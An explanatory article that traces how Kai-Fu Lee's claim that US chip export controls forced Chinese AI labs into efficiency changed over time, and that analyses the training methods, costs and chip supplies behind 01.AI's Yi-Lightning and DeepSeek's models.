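# Kai-Fu Lee's claim that US chip restrictions forced Chinese AI labs into efficiency

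## What Kai-Fu Lee said, and the chip rules he was speaking of

Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said in 2024 and 2025 that US limits on chip exports pushed Chinese labs to train and run AI models with far less computing power than their American rivals. People who think the limits failed, or even helped China, often cite this claim. Lee's own account was more mixed from early on, and by late 2026 he had changed it substantially.

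According to TIME, Lee was born in Taipei, wrote a doctoral dissertation on speech recognition in 1988, then held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft and ran Google in China. He left Google in 2009 to start Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm with about $3 billion in Chinese technology assets. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he founded 01.AI to develop large language models. Rai (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*, that investors valued the company at $1 billion within eight months and that its backers included the e-commerce group Alibaba.

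He is therefore an interested party, though his interest has shifted. In 2024 he was selling 01.AI's own models at prices well below OpenAI's, and a story about doing more with less helped sell them. In January 2025 he announced that 01.AI would stop training giant models (TechNode, 2025). By July 2026 the company was adapting open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers, selling business software built around them, and preparing to list in Hong Kong in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*. Such a company benefits if customers believe that cheap Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Lee is a good source on 01.AI's own decisions, but his claims about the whole Chinese industry deserve more caution.

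### Compute and the export controls

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from GPUs, a type of chip made mainly by the American company Nvidia. Training builds a model from data in one very large job. Thousands of GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. Inference is running the finished model for users, and it splits more easily into small jobs that weaker chips can handle.

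Compute efficiency is how capable a model is for a given amount of compute. A lab's effective compute is its compute multiplied by its compute efficiency, and is a rough measure of what the lab can achieve. A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs ten times the rival's efficiency to match its effective compute.

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The rules kept out the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. Nvidia instead sold China the H800, a version with slower chip-to-chip links, until revised rules stopped those sales in October 2023. For several months of 2023, Chinese labs could therefore legally buy a chip nearly as good as the H100. The government has revised the controls several times since. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) mentions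 the most recent revision, a November 2026 Commerce Department rule on remote access to American AI technology.

Sources describe the purpose of the chip restrictions differently. *How China's AI companies are outmaneuvering US chip sanctions*, in the Israeli business daily Calcalist, described it as limiting China's ability to develop advanced AI models and systems based on them, such as weapons. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, said the purpose was to slow China's chip industry and keep the US ahead in the computing that AI depends on. The London think tank Chatham House (2026), writing about a bill against chip smuggling, said the aim was to slow Chinese AI to give the US more time. Good Chinese models would be much stronger evidence against the policy if it was meant to prevent them than if it was meant to preserve a US lead.

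### "Necessity is the mother of invention"

Lee talked about thrift before he tied it to the chip rules. In March 2024, he said that 01.AI had to be "very, very diligent" in saving GPU costs because a startup that lets a large research staff try every idea soon runs out of money (Fortune, 2024).

Lee brought up chips two months later, when he spoke to Bloomberg from Beijing while launching an office assistant called Wanzhi. He said 01.AI had trained its models on H100s "legally brought into China". "Necessity is the mother of invention," he added, and said the company got all it could from the compute it had. He was speaking only about 01.AI, which had stockpiled H100s before the ban. In the same interview, he said he expected 01.AI to be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5, and that the company cared more about making AI affordable than about building the biggest model. Even in its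 first form, the claim was about getting good results cheaply, and Lee did not say that this would close the gap.

Later in 2024 he used stronger language with the *Wall Street Journal*. Calcalist quoted him as saying that China did not have many AI processors and that the shortage "forces us to develop very efficient AI infrastructure". The word "forces" is his own, but it is less clear whether "us" meant 01.AI or Chinese labs in general.

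Lee's fullest early version of the claim dates from November 2024, when he explained how 01.AI had trained its Yi-Lightning model for what he said was $3 million. He attributed the low cost to 01.AI's "limited access to GPUs due to the US regulations" and to investors valuing Chinese companies less highly than American ones. With less money and trouble getting GPUs, he said, necessity was again the mother of invention. The valuations matter because a company with a low valuation must give up more equity for each dollar it raises, so it will usually buy fewer GPUs even when the law doesn't limit its purchases. TechRadar's article on the remarks, *OpenAI spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4*, led with the export ban and mentioned valuations only in a quotation from Lee.

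In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it said it had trained more cheaply, and on less advanced chips, than Western rivals. Two months later Lee told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Standard in Hong Kong, that the American sanctions were a "double edged sword". He said they caused trouble in the short term but also forced Chinese firms to innovate under constraints. The word "forced" is Reuters' paraphrase this time, but the claim now plainly covered Chinese firms in general.

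His evidence was DeepSeek's work on chain of thought, a method where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI was the first big lab to release a model trained to reason this way, but it hid the full steps from users. Lee said DeepSeek achieved this kind of reasoning through a new form of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. He also thought China had pulled ahead in infrastructure software engineering. That example fits his claim better, because a lab short of chips would want code that gets more work out of each one. The reasoning work shows that DeepSeek had skilled researchers, but they might have done the same work with more GPUs.

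### From a shortage of chips to a shortage of money

Over the next year and a half, Lee talked less about what the controls had forced and more about how little they mattered. In June 2025, a Hong Kong television host asked him whether the chip restrictions would stop Chinese AI. Lee said no, according to Chan's transcript in *Lee: Attracting entrepreneurship around AI most important for HK* (2025). He said China's basic models had caught up and its companies were better at building applications. At the TED AI conference that October, he pointed to funding as an obstacle instead, saying Chinese companies had trouble "getting a company funded as well as OpenAI or Anthropic", VentureBeat reported.

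Lee made his strongest statement about the controls at a Stanford seminar in December 2025, transcribed as *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025). When a student asked about the effect of tighter US controls, Lee answered that American giants believe in training on the largest possible cluster of chips. China could not do that, he said, but its companies did not want to and probably could not afford to, so Washington was "sanctioning something that Chinese companies aren't likely to do anyway". He called the controls "a nuisance" for firms that wanted to spend a billion dollars on training rather than a trillion, and said that some of those firms, such as ByteDance, could train abroad. He considered Chinese-made chips good enough for inference.

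This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim, because if the controls barely hindered Chinese labs, they can't have forced much efficiency on them. Lee did not address the conflict. His host, Richard Dasher, returned to the earlier idea, remarking that constraints on resources often lead to innovation. Lee's answer is still partly compatible with that idea, because the "nuisance" affected companies with budgets of up to about a billion dollars, and those are the companies whose efficiency needs explaining.

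Lee told the same audience that 01.AI had stopped building large models because he saw "no prospect of raising a billion dollars".

In a 2026 interview, Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, Lee was asked directly about the controls. He again called them a double-edged sword and added that "the jury is still out". He said the GPU restrictions were only one factor, and the other was that Chinese companies are practical. Most, he said, are not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic, and they know they cannot spend fifty billion dollars on training. He still thought that people who are "constrained but motivated" find workarounds, and still gave DeepSeek as the best-known example.

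Some harsher remarks from 2026 have weaker sourcing. An AI-assisted profile that accompanies the Stanford transcript says Lee declared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that the controls had "failed" to contain China, and that he blamed any GPU shortage on frugality or insufficient supply. He did speak to Bloomberg at that conference, but The Next Web's summary of the interview reported only his business plans. A second profile on the same website, titled *Kai-Fu Lee*, quotes him without a date as saying that "export controls do not work" and that he had once thought they might, because training takes so many chips. It also quotes him as saying that Chinese models are cheaper because Chinese entrepreneurs and large companies "are poor" and "were forced to make do with however much money they raised". If the quotation is accurate, Lee used the word "forced" as he had in 2024,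 but this time gave lack of money as the cause.

In a September 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Lee said DeepSeek perhaps had 1% to 3% of the GPU power of its American competitors and got almost comparable results, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026). These figures are too rough to measure DeepSeek's efficiency. Taken literally, they would make it about 33 times as efficient as its rivals at 3% of their compute, and 100 times at 1%. But Lee said "perhaps" and "almost", and a lab's GPUs also serve users and run experiments, so their number is a poor guide to the compute behind any one model.

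Lee stated his later view most clearly in November 2026, when he listed three American misconceptions about Chinese AI to *Fortune*. One was that export controls are the main reason Chinese companies turned to models that need less compute. He argued that those companies are naturally more frugal because they have different priorities. "Chinese companies are born to make money," he said. But *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) opens with Lee's view that the restrictions have shaped the Chinese strategy of building competitive models with fewer resources.

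The two statements can both be true, since a restriction may shape a strategy without being the main reason for it. The opening is also the reporter's summary, not a quotation. But Lee's later view does rule out the popular version of his claim, in which the chip rules explain Chinese labs' efficiency more or less by themselves. His view may have changed partly because his business did. But he had already given money as his explanation in March 2024, before the famous line about necessity, and as half of his explanation that November.

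### How far behind he thinks China is

Lee has also estimated how far Chinese AI trails American AI. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that China trailed "by three to six months" and that he had been saying so for a year and a half, according to *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*, a transcript by the blogger mvark (2025). That does not quite agree with what he told Reuters in March 2025, when he put the earlier gap at six to nine months.

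| When | Estimated lag | What Lee was comparing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Three months, previously six to nine | "Some of the core technologies", with China ahead in certain areas | The Standard |
| June 2025 | About three months | DeepSeek's time to catch up with new ideas in ChatGPT | Chan |
| November 2025 | Three to six months | Foundation models, the large general models that applications build on | mvark |
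| 2026 | Six to nine months | Chinese models in general, which he called 90% to 95% as capable | Capgemini |
| November 2026 | Six to 12 months | Chinese open-weight models against those of the biggest US companies | Quiroz-Gutierrez |

The table is weak evidence that China slipped from three months behind to as much as a year, because the estimates measure different things. The shortest concern selected technologies or the best Chinese lab, while the longest cover a whole class of models. Lee did not explain in any of these interviews how he measured the gap. Still, the later figures do not support the idea that efficient engineering was steadily closing it.

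A gap measured in months is hard to interpret because its significance depends on how fast the leaders are improving. In the September 2026 interview, Lee said that AI could handle tasks ten times as long as it could a year before. If growth were steady at that rate, a model six months behind the leader could handle tasks about a third as long, and one 12 months behind could handle tasks a tenth as long.

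### Three claims in one

Arguments that use Lee's remark tend to combine three claims that are easier to judge separately. Calcalist combined them in 2024, reporting that Washington had not crippled Chinese AI and had instead pushed Chinese companies toward other solutions.

One part of Lee's claim is that Chinese labs became efficient. Anyone can test this engineering point against the labs' published designs, training costs and prices.

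Another claim is that the export controls caused the efficiency. Whether they did depends on what the same labs would have done if they had been free to buy as many chips as they could afford. Labs also economize when they are short of money or never meant to build the largest model, and Lee has described Chinese companies in both ways.

The last, that the controls therefore failed, would not follow even if the controls had caused all of the efficiency gains. Suppose a lab has a tenth of its rival's compute, and the shortage drives it to triple its compute efficiency while the rival's stays the same. The lab still has only 30% of the rival's effective compute.

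## How 01.AI and DeepSeek cut the cost of their models

The claim that Chinese labs became efficient rests mainly on two models from late 2024. 01.AI released Yi-Lightning in October, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December. Each lab said it had trained its model on about 2,000 GPUs at a cost of a few million dollars. Their methods overlap a good deal, partly because 01.AI borrowed from DeepSeek.

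### Yi-Lightning

Lee said that 01.AI had trained the model on 2,000 GPUs for $3 million and could run it for 10 cents per million tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. By comparison, Lee said, OpenAI had spent $80 million to $100 million on GPT-4.

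Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, on October 16, 2024, in sixth place, tied with xAI's Grok-2. 01.AI's *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) lists its score as 1287, against 1285 for the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model compared less well on standard tests, scoring 83.5 on the coding test HumanEval, where GPT-4o scored 90.5, and 50.9 on the science questions of GPQA, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.8. 01.AI said this was because it had paid more attention to its own human assessments than to test scores. That is reasonable, but it makes sixth place better evidence that people liked the answers than that the model could solve hard problems.

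01.AI's main saving came from a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary dense model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token, so the model can be very large and still do little arithmetic per token. 01.AI used smaller experts and more of them at once, an idea it credited to DeepSeek's researchers, but it stopped short of the finest division because too many pieces slowed training. It also penalized uneven routing, which would leave other GPUs idle while those holding the most-used experts finished their work.

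Lee described the work on inference as an attempt "to turn a computational problem to a memory problem". To generate each token, a model uses all the text so far. It stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time. With long texts, however, the cache fills the GPU's memory, and each chip can serve fewer users.

01.AI therefore shrank the cache. In three of every four layers, the model uses only a window of recent text. The remaining layers still cover the whole text, but neighboring layers share a cache, which halves what they store. Together, these changes leave an eighth of the original cache plus the small windows. This is consistent with the company's reported saving of up to 82.8%.

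The company also reported ordinary engineering improvements that would have been valuable even to a lab with ten times as many GPUs. Better scheduling kept its GPUs 95% busy when serving many users, where it said 70% or less was typical. Saving the state of a training run took three to five seconds instead of several minutes. The company also used 8-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H800.

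Tom's Hardware estimated that 10 cents was about a thirtieth of what other companies charged for comparable models. This probably overstates the difference in cost, because it compares 01.AI's cost with other companies' prices.

### Whether the $3 million adds up

Tom's Hardware also said that the numbers "do not add up" because 2,000 H100s at $30,000 each would cost $6 million, but the correct total is $60 million. Its bigger mistake was to compare the cost of buying GPUs with the cost of renting them. In January 2025 Lee told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that 01.AI owned no GPUs and trained its models on cloud services, according to *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, KrASIA's translation of the interview. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier report that 01.AI had stockpiled H100s, unless another company held the chips for it.

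The $3 million figure is believable as the cost of renting 2,000 GPUs, or $1,500 per GPU. A 30-day run would take 1.44 million GPU-hours at about $2.08 an hour, and a 45-day run would take 2.16 million GPU-hours at about $1.39 an hour.

At about the same time, DeepSeek assumed that renting an H800 cost $2 an hour, so the 30-day price looks normal. The 45-day price would have been low but possible. A $30,000 chip that runs constantly for four years costs its owner about 86 cents an hour, not counting servers, networking, electricity or profit.

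The arithmetic is consistent with the $3 million figure but can't confirm it. 01.AI's technical report doesn't give the number of GPUs, the length of the training run or the cost, and the only support for the figure is Lee's own claim.

### DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours

DeepSeek published much more, reporting that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s. It priced each GPU-hour at $2, for a total of $5.576 million, a figure that InfoQ (2025) and many others repeated. Pre-training, in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, took 2.664 million of those GPU-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 GPUs.

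*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, provides a way to check the GPU-hours. It reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take about 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours. The hours and the processing speed both come from DeepSeek, but they fit what the hardware can do. They imply that each GPU ran at about 39% of its rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is unremarkable for a large training run. The GPU-hours are therefore quite credible. The dollar figure is less meaningful because it assumes rent on a cluster that DeepSeek owned.

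### Working around the H800's slow links

Nvidia had cut the H800's link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second for what Zhao and colleagues call "regulatory compliance". These links connect the eight GPUs inside one server, and a slower network connects the servers. A mixture-of-experts model puts a heavy load on both because its experts sit on different GPUs, and each token has to travel to its chosen experts and back at nearly every layer.

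DeepSeek's clearest response to the slower links was to avoid tensor parallelism during training. That method splits individual calculations across several GPUs, which then have to combine their partial results constantly. DeepSeek instead assigned different layers and experts to different GPUs, so they exchanged less data. It also fitted each server with eight fast network cards, one per GPU, to make up some of the lost speed.

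DeepSeek then limited each token to experts on at most four servers. V3's router picks eight of the 256 experts in a layer for each token. If the 256 are spread evenly across eight servers, a token's eight experts could all be on different servers, and without the limit the GPU would have to send the token over the network eight times. With the limit, the GPU sends at most four copies over the network, one to each server, and faster links inside the server carry each copy to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

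The remaining transfers take time, so DeepSeek ran them at the same time as calculation. It split each batch of work into two halves and staggered them. While the GPUs calculated on one half, the data for the other half was in transit, and then the two swapped. If the calculation takes at least as long as the transfer, the transfer adds almost no delay. But during training, up to 20 of each H800's processing units were moving data and could not do arithmetic for the model.

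The four-server limit is a less direct response to the export rules than it appears. It reduces traffic on the network between servers, which the H800's redesign had not slowed. The limit would work at least as well with H100s, which have faster links inside the server and can use the same network cards.

The engineers also said that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that they deployed just over 2,000 in the cluster "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

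### Savings that would pay on any chip

Most of what made V3 cheap had little to do with the H800. Zhao and colleagues compared V3 with two dense models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Parameters used per token (billions) | Calculation per token in training (billions of operations) | Cache per token (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 250 | 70 |
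| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 72 | 394 | 328 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 2,448 | 516 |

When V3 appeared, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Meta had used 11 times as much GPU time on Llama 3.1 405B. The figures in the table account for nearly all of that difference, since Llama needs 9.8 times as much calculation per token and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. V3 took less GPU time than Llama mainly because it used a mixture of experts. The work on the H800's links mattered because slow communication could have cancelled much of that saving.

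The small cache comes from a technique DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention. A model normally stores many separate sets of keys and values for each token. V3 compresses them into one shorter list of numbers and stores only that. DeepSeek had already used this technique and its version of mixture of experts in V2, the previous model.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. These take half the memory and the chip can multiply them faster, but their larger rounding errors can build up and spoil a training run. To limit these errors, the engineers scaled small blocks of numbers separately and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25%. The engineers said no open-source large model had used 8-bit training before.

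V3 also speeds up inference by predicting the next two tokens at once. It then checks the second prediction and keeps it 80% to 90% of the time, which makes text generation about 1.8 times as fast.

### What the headline costs leave out

The $3 million and $5.576 million figures each cover one successful training run. They exclude salaries, failed runs, earlier research and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek's figure also excludes its tests of 8-bit training on smaller models. At the $30,000 per chip that Tom's Hardware assumed, DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $61 million, or 11 times its published figure.

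DeepSeek's total computing resources are uncertain. The German technology site heise online, in *DeepSeek*, judged that the $5.6 million was probably only a small part of the total cost. It also reported a claim that the company had access to 60,000 GPUs, including 10,000 H100s imported despite the ban. If so, the V3 cluster was about 3% of the GPUs available to DeepSeek. But the claim is secondhand, and having access to the GPUs doesn't mean DeepSeek owned them.

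Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned that labs choose how to present their compute. DeepSeek had reason to emphasize how little it used, because doing more with less is a more inspiring story than having the biggest cluster.

Both labs used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of stronger ones. DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on outputs from its R1 series, and 01.AI used "multiple advanced models" to write some of the answers on which it trained Yi-Lightning. Neither headline figure includes the cost of building the stronger models.

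American labs' figures for single training runs usually leave out the same costs, so comparing one run with another can be fair. But Lee compares 01.AI's model with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained two years earlier, in 2022. By 2024, 01.AI could use newer chips, read published work on mixture of experts and train on the output of stronger models. The roughly 30-fold difference in cost therefore reflects both 01.AI's own engineering and two years of progress across the industry.

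Willison's comparison is better because Meta released Llama 3.1 405B only five months before V3. But Meta used a dense design, so the factor of 11 does not show how V3 compared with the most efficient American models of the time.

### DeepSeek's 2026 models

The savings DeepSeek claims for its 2026 models are mostly in inference, especially for AI agents, which reread long histories as they work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, with a million tokens of text, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needed 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needed.

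DeepSeek used more compute to train V4-Pro than V3, even though it had become more efficient. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a rough measure of training compute, and by that measure V4-Pro took about three times as much as V3.

For V4, DeepSeek dropped the limit on how many servers a token could visit and reorganized the work to keep training fast. It also overlapped communication and calculation further by handling experts in small waves, so the GPUs can start on one wave while the data for the next is still arriving. In DeepSeek's tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong software that kept the steps separate. DeepSeek also calculated that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of link speed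 for every 6.1 trillion operations per second of computing speed. Beyond that point, faster links bring diminishing returns.

V4.1-Flash followed in September 2026. Its main network has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text. The lower half of the network processes the prompt, and the upper half builds most of its cache directly from the lower half's output, so most of the prompt can skip half of the computation.

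According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, a quarter of what the previous Flash model needed. The new figure is about an eightieth of V3's 70 kilobytes, although the V3 figure assumes 16-bit storage and the new model stores most of its cache in 4 bits. DeepSeek found that the base model, before final training, was comparable to V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. It acknowledged that the finished model still trailed much larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

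DeepSeek (2026) said that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send those requests to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model was ready. It also cut prices. Its off-peak rates per million tokens are $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for input already in the cache, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026). Reusing stored work therefore costs the customer one-fiftieth as much as having the model read the text again. Lee described this trade of calculation for memory in 2024.

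DeepSeek is still short of chips. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and describes an exchange in which Huawei supplies hardware and DeepSeek supplies the engineering that makes the hardware useful for its models. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

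### 01.AI stops training large models

01.AI, by contrast, handed the training of very large models to a joint laboratory led by Alibaba. In mid-December 2024, two months after Yi-Lightning's debut, it told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them. KrASIA reported that Alibaba's Tongyi division made offers to members of the pre-training team and that Alibaba Cloud absorbed the infrastructure team.

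Lee denied that 01.AI had given up pre-training altogether, but he said it would train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning. It would concentrate on smaller, faster models for particular industries and on applications that made money. He still thought very large models were valuable, mainly as "teacher models" whose abilities smaller ones could learn through distillation. But he said only technology giants could afford to train them.

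His reasons were mostly financial. "Startups must carefully allocate every dollar," he said, and he did not think buying more GPU time to train large models was the way to survive. 01.AI's revenue in 2024 was a little over 100 million yuan, or about $14 million. A $3 million training run would have cost about a fifth of that, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

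## Whether the export controls caused the efficiency

The popular version of Lee's claim rests largely on timing. Washington restricted chip sales in October 2022, and by the end of 2024 two Chinese labs had built good models cheaply. The World Economic Forum (2025) drew the causal link directly, writing that the controls "prompted a burst of improvisation and efficiency innovation" across China's AI sector. For that to be right, four things have to be true:

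1. The labs were short of chips.
2. The controls, and not a lack of money, made them short.
3. The shortage led them to methods they would not otherwise have adopted.
4. They became more efficient than labs that could buy chips freely.

The last condition matters because labs everywhere become more efficient each year, so the export controls aren't needed to explain why a Chinese lab improved at the usual rate.

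Nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done if they had been free to buy as many chips as they could afford. The export controls applied to all of them at once, so there is no unrestricted Chinese lab to compare them with, and American labs differ from them in funding, staff and much else.

### How many chips the labs had

Rai reported in Bloomberg that, besides the H100s it had stockpiled, 01.AI got more from its investor Alibaba and added some H800s, which does not suggest a company in great difficulty over its chip supply. The US had barred sales of the H100 to China five months before Lee founded 01.AI, so if the stockpiled H100s arrived legally, another company probably bought them.

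DeepSeek started with chips from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, began buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before any controls existed, according to Fortune (2025). By 2023 High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100.

Estimates of DeepSeek's later chip holdings vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation and had spent more than $500 million on GPUs. Heise online broke the 50,000 down into 10,000 H100s from the gray market, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a later export model less suited to training. Nvidia denied the claim about H100s and said DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

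Minutes of an investor meeting, leaked in July 2026, put DeepSeek's computing resources much lower, at the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series GPUs, most of them delivered in the previous two months (Zhang, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). DeepSeek would then have had fewer than 10,000 before those deliveries, whereas the SemiAnalysis estimate includes 20,000 H100s and H800s alone. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money has reason to stress a shortage of computing power. But Liang reportedly paused a further funding round because the leak frustrated him, which suggests the minutes are at least partly genuine (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*).

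Whether DeepSeek was short of chips also depends on how its supply compared with that of American labs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the American lab Anthropic, cited the reported figure of 50,000 chips. He guessed that the major US labs had only two or three times as many, and concluded that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than they were. According to the leaked minutes, however, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leading American companies' computing power.

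*Inside the Chinese AI labs where America's AI controls created its toughest competitor* (Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, Exponential View, 2026) estimates that the US had three times as much usable AI compute as China in 2023 and almost eight times as much by the start of 2026. Every Chinese lab Azhar and Petrovic met said it did not have enough compute. Nathan Lambert, who was on the same trip, described a "desperation for more Nvidia chips" in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. American companies also complain of shortages, but they can order the newest chips.

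The shortage is therefore much better established for 2026 than for 2024, when 01.AI and DeepSeek trained the models that made the claim famous.

### Chips or money

The best testimony for Lee's claim comes from Liang. In July 2024 a Chinese interviewer asked him whether DeepSeek planned to raise funds. "Money has never been the problem for us," he answered, according to ChinaTalk's translation, *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. He said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips. Liang knew DeepSeek's budget, and he said this five months before V3 came out. But his answer may not hold for other Chinese startups, few of which had a hedge fund to finance them.

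By 2026 DeepSeek was short of money as well. In the leaked minutes, Liang mentioned both the purchase restrictions and China's lower investment in AI. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as today's largest, even if it spent all its new funding on compute. The company had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion.

Money limited 01.AI more than the export controls did. In May 2024 it was completing a $250 million funding round, according to Rai. The 2,000 GPUs that Lee said it used for Yi-Lightning would have cost almost a quarter of that at $30,000 each. Even without the controls, 01.AI could not have afforded ten times as many, which would have cost $600 million to buy or about $350 million a year to rent at $2 per GPU per hour.

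Much of China's AI industry also has less money than its American counterpart. Chinese AI startups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion, according to Azhar and Petrovic. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. Brookings attributes Chinese labs' lack of compute to both the controls and limited capital. The two causes are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to fund a lab that can't buy the chips it needs.

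Price competition gave the labs another reason to economize. In May 2024 DeepSeek reduced the cost of running its V2 model to one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the figure for GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba then cut their own prices. War on the Rocks describes price wars fierce enough to destroy margins across the Chinese industry. A lab in that market has to lower its inference costs however many chips it owns. This competition can't explain V2's efficiency, because V2 started the price war, but it probably explains much of the later work on inference.

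### What the shortage changed

DeepSeek's work around the H800's slow links is the strongest evidence for Lee's claim. A lab with H100s would have had less reason to avoid tensor parallelism, and DeepSeek's engineers connected their choices to the chip's limits.

In a newer case, the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Each chip had less memory than an H800, and memory became the main bottleneck. Meituan divided the training work among the chips in six ways and devised an additional method for spreading out a large block of stored word patterns. It also grouped the machines into sets of up to 48 with fast internal links, which it said raised training speed by about 30%. Cunningham thought the model's design also seemed to reflect the hardware's limits.

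Workarounds like these mainly recover performance that weaker chips would otherwise lose. Cunningham estimated that Nvidia's GB300 delivers eight to ten times as much training as one of Huawei's recent chips, and concluded that China was approaching self-sufficiency "at a substantial efficiency cost". Overcoming a slow network is difficult, but engineers who do it do not necessarily get more out of each unit of compute than engineers with a fast one.

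The methods that saved the most had less to do with the controls. Google published a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters in 2021, the year before the controls began. Amodei thinks DeepSeek's contribution was to push that design further and manage the key-value cache better.

The origin of the smaller cache is less clear. Liang said that multi-head latent attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention methods were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work. Liang did not mention chips in that answer, but elsewhere in the interview he said DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models from limited resources. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS traced DeepSeek's optimization methods to High-Flyer, which suggests that DeepSeek's engineers learned some of these methods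 in finance.

Liang came close to Lee's argument at the leaked investor meeting. He said American labs take cost less seriously than DeepSeek does, and "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability" (translation by Momentum Works, 2026). His explanation is plausible, though he was promoting his company, and a shortage of money would have the same effect as export controls.

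Scarcity also makes it harder to find better methods. Labs find them by running experiments, which take up most of their compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI accepted that a lab short of compute has more reason to risk using an unproven algorithm, while a rich lab loses more if a huge training run fails. But it pointed out that OpenAI and Google had developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models with plenty of compute. It thought labs with less compute were, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly. Chinese researchers told Azhar and Petrovic that less compute meant fewer experiments and smaller models.

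With unrestricted access to chips, DeepSeek would probably still have used a mixture of experts and a compressed cache, because both save money on any hardware. But it would have had little reason to work around slow links between chips, and it would probably have run more experiments and trained a larger model. 01.AI would probably have built something close to Yi-Lightning, since it couldn't have afforded much more.

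### DeepSeek-V3 and the falling cost of AI

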